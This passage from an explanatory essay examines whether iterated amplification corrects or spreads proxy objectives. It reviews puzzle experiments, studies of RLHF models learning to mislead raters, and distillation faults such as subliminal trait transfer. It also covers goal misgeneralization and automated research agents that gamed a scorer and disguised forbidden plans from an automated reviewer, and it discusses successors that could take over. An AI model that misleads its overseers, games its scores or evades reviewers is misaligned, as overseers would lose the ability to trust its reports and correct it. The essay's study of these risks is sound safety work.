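| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable that depends on earlier variables | Ask for the two variables it depends on, then look up the result | 6,000 |
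| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern | Put 0 in the first open place, then 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label that belongs to a group of connected points | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The number of steps from x to y in a network of one-way links | Ask for the first point on the route, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

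H sees the question but never the whole puzzle, much as a person might have to ask about a hundred-page design document without reading it. To learn small facts, such as where a single shuffle sends position 2, H asks a "primitive question", which the computer always answers correctly, while copies of the agent answer all of H's other questions.

### One question, split once

Take a shuffle of eight positions. It sends the item at position 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5 and 5 back to 1. The other three positions form a loop of their own, from 3 to 8 to 6 and back to 3. Where does the item that starts at position 1 end up after 13 shuffles? Writing σ for one shuffle, H uses the rule

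σ¹³(1) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(1)))

1. H asks a copy where an item at position 1 goes in six shuffles. The copy answers 4.
2. H asks another copy where an item at position 4 goes in six shuffles. The answer is 2.
3. H asks the primitive question of where one shuffle sends position 2, and learns that it is 7.

The agent then trains on the question about 13 shuffles and the answer 7, without seeing the steps. Once it answers such questions well, H can solve a question about 26 shuffles by asking the agent about 13 twice. H needs no help with two or three shuffles, and each further level of splitting doubles the range, so five levels cover every number up to 63.

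A wrong answer easily goes unnoticed in this process. If the first copy had said 3, the second copy would have correctly replied that six shuffles return position 3 to itself, and H would have concluded that the item ends up at 8, with no reason to suspect an error.

Suppose that distillation spoils a fraction δ of the answers at every level, and that the errors are independent. H needs two correct answers from copies to move up a level, so the accuracy squares each time and then shrinks again in distillation:

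accuracy after d levels = (1 − δ)^(2ᵈ − 1)

If δ were 1%, the agent would get 99% right on two or three shuffles but only 73% on 32 or more. In the experiments, the team's accuracy at each level was only slightly below the agent's at the level beneath it, so either the losses must have been much smaller than 1% or the network must have corrected some of the errors.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) analyses this kind of accumulation in models that reason in steps. It distinguishes steps that fail because no proposal contains a useful action from steps that fail because the selector passes over a useful one. More proposals make a useful action more likely to appear, but they don't help if the selector can't recognise it.

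H faces both problems in the shortest-path puzzle. H asks a copy of the agent for the first point on the route from x, then gets a second suggestion. Half the time this comes from another copy, and half the time H picks a random neighbour of x, which brings in routes that the agent would never have suggested. If both suggestions are neighbours of x, H asks copies for the distance from each to the destination and keeps the closer one. The agent therefore helps to judge its own suggestions, and H can choose a bad route if a copy underestimates the remaining distance.

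### Training on a teacher that keeps changing

For most of the training, a second model, H′, took H's place by imitating H. H′ had to keep learning because better answers from the copies put H in situations that H′ hadn't seen.

The agent's target also moved whenever the agent changed. To steady the target, the researchers built the team from an average of the agent's versions over about 1,000 training batches instead of the latest version. Early trials suggested that this made training more stable without slowing it much.

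Training began with puzzles of size 8. Whenever the agent correctly predicted at least 85% of the team's answers, the researchers made the puzzles larger, up to size 64. This threshold measured agreement with the team, so an agent that had learned the team's mistakes could also have reached it. The researchers separately tested the agent against the true answers.

When the copies' answers were inconsistent or inconclusive, H returned a question mark. Predicting question marks is a very simple proxy that an agent can learn without learning to solve anything, so the researchers left question marks out when they calculated the 85%. They could do this because they knew exactly which answer was the empty one, but a designer who trains an agent to write reports has no list of empty answers to exclude.

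### The comparison with correct answers

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of network directly on the true answers. Both methods solved all five puzzles, and amplification was at most modestly slower. It needed about twice as much computation per question because the team had to produce each answer before the agent could learn it.

Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, while the scheme used the 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H shown in the table. The agent in the scheme also trained on a huge number of questions, but H′ and copies of the agent supplied the answers. H only had to show how to split a question and combine the replies, which is much easier to learn than the whole task. The researchers expected realistic tasks to need far more examples from H, because predicting a person might require a good language model.

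The experiments are decent evidence that an agent can learn stably from a teacher built largely out of itself, even without an outside score for its answers. The researchers acknowledged that the experiments provide no evidence that people can split interesting problems into useful pieces, because the puzzles came with perfect rules for splitting and the program that stood in for the human (H) always followed them.

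### Planting errors in the overseer

Möhn dropped the assumption that H is perfect. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, he proposed to plant failures in the overseer and find out when amplification raises or lowers the failure rate. He also wanted to know whether the scheme always needs reliability amplification, in which several copies combine their answers so that the group errs less often than one copy. He planned to test the 2018 system and a new version that used reinforcement learning.

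The experiments started with a tiny model on easy puzzles, which made mistakes in the code quick to find. In one encouraging result, the agent learned to be more reliable than the team training it, whereas in the 2018 runs it had always been less accurate.

Both results make sense if the planted errors were scattered. If the team gives a wrong position 10% of the time, and a different one each time, the correct position is still by far the most common answer to any type of question, so a network that outputs the most likely answer will almost always be right. Scattered rating errors should do limited damage for the same reason. If an overseer reverses one rating in ten at random, a correct answer still earns a high rating nine times as often as a wrong one.

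An error that follows a rule is much worse. If H always forgets the extra single shuffle when the number of shuffles is odd, the agent learns to treat three shuffles as two, seven as four and 63 as 32, replacing every number with the largest power of two that doesn't exceed it. Averaging can't remove this mistake, because every example of the same question contains it. An overseer who is always impressed by cost figures makes the same kind of error, so Möhn's encouraging result gives little reassurance about proxies.

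He said the rest of his results either confirmed his understanding of the code or were useless because of his mistakes. He reported experiments only on the supervised version. For the reinforcement-learning version, he wrote an analysis of how to build it but went no further, so he never made the comparison he had planned or found out when the rounds raise or lower the error rate.

In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), Möhn explained why he stopped. Christiano had paid for nine months of his work between January 2019 and January 2020, and two funds then rejected Möhn's grant applications. He thought his results "weren't obviously good enough" to persuade Christiano to continue. He also regretted starting with projects before studying enough machine learning. His departure left the scheme's most direct test of overseer errors unfinished, but his reasons for leaving aren't evidence against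 the scheme.

### Recent loops that resemble the scheme

There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that runs the full loop with language models and tracks errors round by round, although a search of research papers could miss one reported elsewhere. Several projects have run parts of the loop.

*SAGE-32B* (2026) presents a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline for a model that uses software tools, but despite the similar name, it differs from the scheme because a separate, larger model supplies the training examples. An error in a separate teacher may be just as harmful as one in H's team, but the student's own mistakes can't feed back into its training through that teacher.

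*CycleDistill* (2025) comes closer because its translation models repeatedly train on their own translations. Bad synthetic data in one cycle could lower chrF, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation's sequences of letters match those of a reference, by up to 30 or 40 points. Later cycles compounded the damage, though training on accurate data could repair it. These errors were large enough to show up in the score, but a proxy that raised the score would not have prompted anyone to look for a repair.

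*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) trained a model to write programs in a small string-transformation language, using only those of its own outputs that an interpreter had verified as correct. Performance rose steadily from round to round, but the gains didn't accelerate. With many attempts per problem, the original model overtook the trained one in every run. Training had apparently made correct answers easier to find without expanding the range of problems the model could solve.

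That ceiling may not apply to iterated amplification, because H splits the question in every round, while a filter only selects correct answers. But the exact check also kept wrong answers out of training, and H can't do this for a question that nobody can check.

### What a puzzle with one right answer leaves out

An answer to one of the 2018 puzzles is a position, a label or a number, so it has no tone or sources and can't leave out an inconvenient fact. A correct answer tells whoever asked what they wanted to know. A score for correctness therefore also measures how well the answer informs the reader, and an agent can't do well at one and badly at the other, even with more rounds or a larger network.

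Such puzzles can still reveal a wrong rule learned from correct answers. In wildcard search, suppose only 8 of the 64 possible strings have a non-zero value and the pattern leaves one place open. The sum then covers two strings and is zero about 77% of the time. An agent that always answers zero would look fairly competent on these questions but fail on patterns with many open places. The researchers could see such a failure at once because they had the true answers.

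The primitive questions also correct many errors that would survive elsewhere. In the shortest-path puzzle, H gives a distance of 1 only after checking that a direct link exists, and otherwise adds one to the distance that a copy reports. Suppose the agent starts out reporting a distance of 1 for every pair of points and learns each round's answers perfectly. After the first round it can't report 1 for points without a direct link, and after the second it can't report 2 for points that are three steps apart. Each round removes some underestimates because correct answers for short distances raise the answers for longer ones. When a summary is misleading, H has no comparable fact to correct the next answer.

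Research on current models often relies on exact scores too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* used public benchmarks to measure whether automated researchers had reduced failures such as deception. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues' *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warned that on "fuzzy" research tasks, which people find hard to supervise, AI agents could produce compelling but badly misleading safety assessments even without intending sabotage. A benchmark with an answer key would probably miss this problem, as would the 2018 puzzles.

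### A test that separates marks from effect

A small experiment could go further by having one group of people rate answers and another act on them. The ten tests of an engineering plan are enough for this, with the same odds and payoffs as before (10 for adopting a sound plan and −20 for an unsound one).

The agent sees all ten test results and sends one of two messages. It can give a tally, such as "two passed, eight failed", or it can describe the two passed tests in detail, with figures. A rater who sees only the message scores how informative it is, and training uses that score. A separate reader gets the same message and decides whether to adopt the plan. The designers record the value of that decision but never use it in training.

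A reader who sees the tally should adopt the plan if at least six tests passed. This rule is right about 90% of the time and gains about 3.8 per plan. A reader who trusts two detailed passes adopts nearly every plan, since even most unsound plans pass at least two tests. That reader is right about 57% of the time and loses about 3.5 per plan.

Now suppose, purely for illustration, that raters give the tally 6 out of 10 and the detailed message 8. Training would then push the agent towards detailed messages, and the two measures would separate:

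| Share of detailed messages | Average rating | Average value of the reader's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 7.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 7.8 | −2.8 |

Christiano and colleagues worried about this pattern on a much larger scale when they contrasted users' satisfaction with long-term benefit to society. The experiment could also have the opposite result if raters are not misled by the detailed message and prefer the tally. Ratings and decisions would then improve together.

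The designers would need at least two rounds to test iterated amplification rather than just training on ratings. From the second round on, some raters could question copies of the current agent before scoring, while others worked alone. If the copies disclosed how many tests had failed, the assisted raters should give the detailed message a lower score. But if the copies had learned to mention only passes, their help might make the ratings worse.

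Each round should use new readers, because someone who had learned that the agent always describes two passes would learn almost nothing from those passes and would stop being misled. The designers would also need enough decisions to see a gradual change. About 30 decisions in each group would usually be enough to tell an agent that always sends the tally from one that always sends the detailed message, but detecting a rise in detailed messages from 10% to 30% through the readers' decisions alone would take about 500 decisions in each round.

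Even a very small network could choose between two fixed messages, but the designers would have supplied the misleading one. To test whether an agent discovers misleading messages on its own, they could let a language model write any summary of up to 50 words. The plans would still have known odds and payoffs, so the designers could score the readers' decisions in the same way whatever the summaries said.

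## Evidence from language models trained on judgements and on other models

Language models can be convincing without being correct, unlike a network that solved the 2018 puzzles, and developers already train them in ways that resemble iterated amplification. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. This is close to approval-based distillation. Developers also train new models on text that earlier models wrote, which is closer to imitation.

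The training of these language models lacks two parts of iterated amplification. No person splits each task and combines the answers of several copies of the model, so the overseer is usually a person working quickly or a single earlier model. Developers test new models for particular failures, but they have no check that a training step has preserved alignment, which the inductive argument for iterated amplification requires. A proxy objective in one of these models is therefore weak evidence against iterated amplification as a whole, but better evidence about what models can learn through distillation from a weak overseer.

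### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward. The oracle reward is 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward is an easily computed substitute for that verdict, and the model trains only on this reward.

In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test for the problem, about 34 on average. In a pilot study, people had checked a program with only two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each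 answer and 10 programming students ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval after training | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model of general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model built for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

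Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Suppose half the answers are correct and people accept 70% of the correct ones. Using the figures in the first row, an accepted answer would be correct about 60% of the time before training and 50% after, so acceptance would no longer be evidence that an answer was right.

The trained model made up statistics, picked out supportive fragments of the passage and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the earlier model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. Its programs were harder to read, so people relied more on their own few tests. When the researchers trained on the oracle reward instead, the model was correct more often and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the original reward signal was at fault, since the model learned the behaviour that the training reward reinforced.

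The most serious challenge concerns how the researchers built that signal. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models saw only the question, the two options and the model's argument, not the passage. The model being trained saw a passage cut to 482 tokens, and in about 86–88% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

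They then repeated the first setting in the table with a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning, and gave both models the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and the reasoning. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the full passage accounted for most of the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the reasoning seems to have prevented the decline.

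Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The people in the original study did have the passage, so the finding that they accepted more wrong answers from that trained model still holds. But that study no longer gives much reason to think that ordinary RLHF produces nearly as large an effect.

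The flawed set-up is still informative about iterated amplification. If neither the judge nor the agent can tell which answer is right, the agent can earn reward only by being persuasive. H would be in the judge's position on any question where the copies couldn't supply the missing facts. Once the judge and the agent both had the passage, being right became an effective way to earn reward, which is roughly what Christiano hoped informed oversight would achieve.

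### A reward model that mistakes means for ends

The signal can be wrong even when the people who supply the judgements choose well. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she likes them will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

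Reward models usually learn from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. Marklund and his co-authors assumed that a person comparing stretches h and h′ also considers what each is likely to lead to:

P(person prefers h) = σ( R(h) + V(h) − R(h′) − V(h′) )

R is the reward during the stretch, V is the further reward the person expects after it ends, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The standard method leaves out both V terms, so it attributes V's effect on the choice to R. The researchers proved that if people compare single steps from the same starting point, and there are enough comparisons to link every situation to every other, the learned reward equals V plus a constant.

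They also showed how badly this can turn out, using an environment with three states. The reward per step is 0 in a waiting state, −1 in a preparatory state and M in a goal state. An agent that tries to leave the waiting state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step, and from the goal it returns to the waiting state. Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A full circuit takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the preparatory state is +5 because people rightly see it as progress. Under the learned reward, a circuit averages about 1.03 per step, while staying in the preparatory state gives 5. The agent therefore stays there for good, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

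Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Earlier researchers had trained an agent on a learned reward that credited it for climbing a ladder on the way to a key. Completing the level would have ended the game and stopped the reward, so the agent stayed on the top rung.

Many signs that an answer will be informative are also steps toward producing one. H may prefer a draft in which the agent has just found a relevant source, because a good answer will probably follow. If the agent learns to value finding sources for its own sake, it will keep finding them and put off answering.

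The problem comes from adding up such ratings over time. An agent that maximised only the overseer's rating of its next step would leave the preparatory state, because the goal has a higher V. This supports rating each step on foresight alone, as MONA does, provided the overseer's expectations are right.

The result about slight confusion between means and ends covers only this three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the goal is hard to revisit and a promising intermediate state is easy to stay in, but they leave a general theorem to later work. They ran no experiments on language models. In their account, the signal is wrong even though the people who provided it made no mistake.

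### Students that take over a teacher's faults

A model can also learn from another model without a human rater. In one common form of distillation, a small student model writes answers and a larger teacher model scores them by how likely it would have been to write the same thing. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores favour correct answers by having students write 16 answers to each question and comparing the scores of correct and incorrect ones.

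A 12-billion-parameter Gemma teacher favoured a wrong answer over a right one on 22.8% of fairly hard mathematics problems. On SuperGPQA, a difficult test of general knowledge, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen teacher did so on 59.7% of questions, and a 32-billion-parameter one on 65.6%. Larger teachers were usually a little better, but not always. In these cases the signal is wrong, and a student that learns from it perfectly will get worse.

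Zhan and colleagues then made some teachers easier to learn from and others harder, by training them to solve their tasks while writing more like a small model or less like it. The teachers that were harder to learn from remained just as good at the tasks. On the same mathematics problems, the original Gemma teacher got 63.9% right and the harder version got 64.9%. But a student that started at 41.3% rose to 52.3% with the easier teacher and fell to 16.5% with the harder one.

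Both teachers would have passed a test of their answers, though one ruined its student. This is a warning for iterated amplification, whose designers might want to approve each team by such a test. Zhan and his co-authors produced the bad teacher deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often one would arise by accident. But a slow team of H and several copies writes very differently from a small, fast agent, so the gap between teacher and student could be large.

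To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers examined questions that the students had usually answered correctly before distillation but got wrong afterwards. Many of the new answers, especially to factual questions, were fluent, confident and false. The researchers hypothesise that the teachers had learned to guess during reinforcement learning. If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores. The student would then learn to answer as confidently as the teacher without having the teacher's knowledge.

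If the hypothesis is right, the original fault was a scoring rule that rewarded guessing, and the student accurately copied the resulting behaviour. But this is only a hypothesis, based on reading failed answers from students of deliberately altered teachers. A direct test would compare students of two teachers that have the same factual knowledge and differ only in their tendency to guess.

Other students reached a correct intermediate answer, announced that they would check it, and then changed it to a wrong one. When the researchers gave a teacher the student's text up to that point, the teacher kept the correct answer 89–95% of the time. These students seem to have learned to write the words of a check without learning to check. Because the teacher mostly behaved correctly at that point, the students seem more likely to have learned the wrong rule than to have copied a bad habit.

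### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The faults in the last experiment could show up in the students' training material, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can also pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. They gave a teacher a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls as well. They found that misalignment could spread the same way, through data that looked harmless.

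Cloud and colleagues pointed out that the effect required the teacher and student to share a base model. In ordinary distillation, developers can avoid the effect by choosing a different base model for the student. In iterated amplification, the natural way to make A[n+1] is to train the same kind of network again, perhaps from the same starting point, so the teacher and student might well share a base model in every round. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledged that the traits were simple ones, such as favourite animals and trees, and that the mechanism was unclear.

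Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a particular shortcut in training. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and r, the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. Nief and co-authors trained students on 10,000 number sequences at many ranks. A preference for cats passed to the students most strongly at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't pass at all. The effect faded when the rank was too low or too high, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

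The effect also depended on the prompt. An untrained Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, a student answered "wolf" up to 50.4% of the time when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training, which identified the model as Qwen. With no instruction, the rate at the same rank was 12.9%. The researchers removed most of the effect by switching off the learned correction at the word "Qwen" and leaving it on everywhere else.

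These results make the effect look much less dependable as a way for a trait to spread. But Nief and colleagues could study only models with public weights. The original effect was most reliable in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them. Also, because the effect depends on the prompt, a designer who audited an agent with a differently worded instruction could miss a trait that appeared whenever H used the usual one.

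The numbers were acceptable answers to the prompts, and a judge would have had no reason to mark them down, but the student generalised wrongly from them. Nief and his co-authors suggest that the preference helps the student reproduce small regularities in the teacher's choice of digits. If so, the preference is a kind of proxy, because it accompanied success in training and appeared as behaviour nobody had asked for.

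### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) looked for cases where an agent learned the wrong goal even though the feedback was correct throughout training. In their main example, an agent in a three-dimensional world earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. It doesn't know the order, but during training it shares the world with an expert that does. The agent learned to follow the expert, and usually got the order right on its first try.

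The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it, moving skilfully around every obstacle and collecting one penalty after another, although it could see the penalties and would have done better to stand still. The training signal had been correct, since the agent had only ever earned reward for the right order, but in training, following its partner had led to the same behaviour as visiting the spheres in the right order.

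They reserved the term for failures like this one, in which the agent remains competent. When they turned the agent's view upside down, the agent merely got stuck near the top of the map. A competent agent with the wrong goal can do much worse than a confused one, which usually scores about zero.

Another of their examples is a small version of the problem with learned corrigibility. They showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of working out a sum such as x + y − 3. Each contained exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for their values before answering. It then handled sums with one or three unknowns well, but given 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" Its instructions were to answer once it knew all the values, but its behaviour fitted the rule "ask the user something first" better. Both rules fitted all ten examples, so an overseer who saw only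 those might have praised the model for consulting the user.

In an example with trees, the agent's own progress created the new situation. The agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While it was clumsy, chopping better always increased its reward, so its experience didn't distinguish "chop sustainably" from "chop as fast as you can". Once it became skilful, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and more training couldn't bring them back.

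Iterated amplification is designed to make its agents more skilful every round, so it could produce this kind of change. Christiano's remedy of training on new situations as they appear worked slowly in the first version of the tree example, but failed in the second because the damage was permanent.

More varied training can prevent some of these failures. In a game with apples, shields and monsters, agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone, because monsters had almost always been present in training. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen the game without monsters, and they went back to collecting apples.

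Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, turn this remedy into a theory. They propose describing what we want as a large collection of separate requirements, training on some of them and testing on others. Each requirement has its own loss ℓ, its own set of situations D and a threshold τ for acceptable performance. The learner h should minimise the chance of failing a requirement drawn at random:

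P( E[ℓ(h, x)] > τ )

where E is the average over situations x from D. A self-driving car illustrates the reason for the thresholds. If the car learns by imitating human drivers, a tiny improvement on wide, empty roads can outweigh a disastrous response to a rare hazard. With separate thresholds, better imitation on empty roads earns nothing further once it is good enough, and can't pay for a failure on the hazards.

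The theory also indicates how much testing this would take. Its simplest method needs 3,506 new requirements to estimate the gap between performance on the training requirements and on requirements in general, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Somebody has to write these new requirements, which must come from the same population as the ones the agent will meet. The agent that follows its partner would fail a test with an unreliable partner, but somebody would first have to realise that partners might be unreliable.

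### Agents that satisfy a scorer

Chen and colleagues put into practice the idea of training on several requirements and testing on another. Their automated researchers were agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents at a time tried to reduce one failure, such as deception, in a small language model. For up to two days, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor and received a score.

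The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. This makes it hard to succeed by exploiting a weakness in a single test. On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the researchers used only one benchmark for the score, the gains didn't generalise.

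The agents nevertheless sometimes pursued the score itself. The researchers flagged and excluded 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score better by chance. In 10 it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. None of the 39 became the method that the researchers reported for a failure, and the only one to reach the top three on its leaderboard was a resubmitted method that scored well by chance.

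Rerunning works because scores vary by chance. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the best of ten identical runs will score about 4.6 points above the true value on average, although the model is no better. Picking the highest-scoring method creates the same bias even when nobody cheats. Chen and his co-authors acknowledged that each winning method had the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores and that its score was therefore too high.

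The limit on lost ability shows how selection can satisfy a rule while undermining its purpose. The researchers rejected a method if its scores on general tests were clearly worse than the original model's, but with the number of questions they used, a drop had to reach roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet all ten passed. The agents needn't have exploited this weakness deliberately, since a search through many methods will tend to find gains that come with losses the check can't detect.

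The signal is imperfect because it rewards luck and doesn't penalise moderate losses, but the cheating agents weren't being trained on it. Their inclination to cheat came from Claude's earlier training, and we can't tell from the study whether that training rewarded such behaviour or whether the model generalised wrongly from good feedback. The 2.4% figure includes only what another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 detected when it read the agents' work, and Chen and colleagues noted that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

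One of their experiments is the closest in this group to iterated amplification. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet on a standard index. Sonnet could do this only by writing training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best data set, of roughly 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

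That is encouraging for the idea that a weaker model can help align its successor. But Sonnet received the audit's results after each attempt, so it didn't have to judge for itself whether Opus was aligned. In iterated amplification, H and the copies would have to make that judgement themselves.

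## Whether later rounds correct a proxy or spread it

If copies of A[3] write summaries that only look informative, H may notice and train A[4] on better ones, or pass the fault on. A crude model shows what is in dispute:

x[n+1] = (1 − c) x[n] + e

Here x[n] is how far A[n] departs from what the designers want, c is the share of that departure that H and the copies remove in the next round, and e is the new error that distillation adds. If c is 0.5 and e is 1, x rises towards 2 and levels off. If c is 0 and e is still 1, x grows by 1 every round. People who disagree about whether later rounds correct a proxy or spread it mostly disagree about the size of c.

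### The case for correction

Christiano expected later rounds to correct a proxy because of what he called the basin of attraction around corrigibility. He argued in *Corrigibility* that agents generally prefer to build agents that share their own preferences, so an agent with a distorted version of the overseer's preferences would pass the distortion on. But a corrigible agent would prefer to build agents that share the overseer's preferences, even if it knows those preferences only roughly.

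He compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where someone who strays up one side tends to come back down, rather than along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall. He admitted that this was a simplification. Some small changes to a mind would undoubtedly make it fall, so designers have to build agents whose likely successors stay in the ravine.

Christiano thought the same applied to amplification. In his view, the values of H's team may drift as the team becomes more capable, but the team will keep trying to correct the drift unless the drift destroys its corrigibility. Designers could then treat failures as separate events instead of worrying about slight deviations in every round. He also expected smarter agents to be better at predicting what the overseer would object to.

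A corrigible agent can't fix a fault it can't recognise. For such faults, Christiano relied on the distinction between honest mistakes and misaligned effort, claiming in *Amplification Discussion Notes* that honest mistakes are much less concerning. One reason to agree is that a misaligned agent uses its abilities to keep a fault in place, whereas nobody defends an honest mistake once it is found.

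But an honest mistake can produce a successor that defends itself. The notes list three ways an AI could end up with an unaligned successor or fall behind while trying to avoid one. It might build one before it knows enough to be careful. It might see the danger but need so much research to avoid it that less careful AIs overtake it. Or it might give less weight to later outcomes and knowingly build a successor that is useful for a while and then takes over. If that weight falls by 10% per step, a takeover 50 steps away gets only about 0.5% of the weight of an immediate one. The notes treat the first as the serious problem, and it matters a great deal here because H's team builds a successor in every round.

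### Errors that nobody on the team can see

Rade granted that voting among copies will almost certainly remove any error that an aligned copy can identify, but he worried about small errors that no copy identifies. Such an error passes into the next agent. H may then work with thousands of copies of that agent, and the error appears in different forms in their answers. Distillation teaches the following agent all of those forms. Rade called this hidden error amplification.

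Rade compared the result to a random walk with thousands of extremely small steps in each round. Voting keeps each agent close to the corrigible behaviour of the agent before it, but that behaviour has already drifted from where it started, and nothing corrects the drift.

The walk goes further when its steps share a direction. If each round takes 1,000 steps of length 0.001 in random directions, the walk typically ends up about 0.03 from its start after one round and 0.3 after a hundred. If every step goes the same way, the distances are 1 and 100. A proxy that raises the overseer's ratings would give the steps a common direction, because training reinforces whatever the overseer rates highly.

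Hidden errors can also make correction look better than it is. Suppose that in each round the team removes half of the existing visible error, and then one unit of new error is added, 90% of it visible and 10% hidden. The visible error settles at 1.8 units. The hidden error grows by 0.1 units a round, so it stays smaller than the visible error until round 18 but reaches 10 units after a hundred rounds. Designers who ran only the first few rounds would conclude that correction works.

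However, A[6] is more capable than A[2], so its copies may notice errors that A[2]'s copies missed. If later teams found and removed just 5% of the hidden error each round, it would level off at about 2. Rade's argument holds only if the error stays hidden as the agents improve. This is plausible if each agent learned from answers containing the error and so has no reason to think it unusual, but he didn't show that it happens.

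Armstrong reached a similar picture through a different argument. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, he described the scheme as "a random walk in the space of minds" in which imperfect local criteria determine each step, and he saw no reason to expect it to end somewhere good. H's values are incomplete and contradictory, so H has to settle them during the process. A religious fanatic might decide not to endorse doubt. An H who values friendship but never defines it in detail might end up with a world where some empty ritual has replaced it. In terms of the model, Armstrong doubted that there is a fixed point from which to measure x.

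### What has to survive each round

Armstrong also objected that "preserve alignment" isn't a valid concept, because an agent is aligned only under certain conditions. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. Whether an AI should kill a pigeon depends on whether the pigeon is the last male passenger pigeon or a common one in a city with far too many. A copy of A[n] that is driving someone to a meeting would need to know this before deciding whether to swerve. H could give every copy the full context, but the copies are supposed to work safely on small parts of a task without it.

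Later in 2018, Armstrong discussed the inductive argument with Christiano. He pointed out that A[n] may behave well only because it lacks power or hasn't thought of certain policies, so good behaviour needn't carry over to A[n+1]. Christiano confirmed that he meant something stronger than good behaviour. An aligned agent, in his sense, takes no unaligned actions and also assesses more capable agents in a way that preserves alignment, including their ability to assess the agents after them. Armstrong agreed that this property passes from round to round by definition, but found it far less intuitive. People would have to ensure that A[0] is aligned, that it will approve only aligned successors, that those successors will do the same, and so on.

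For any concept of alignment C, Armstrong expected one of four outcomes, and thought the first three more likely:

1. C doesn't carry over from one round to the next.
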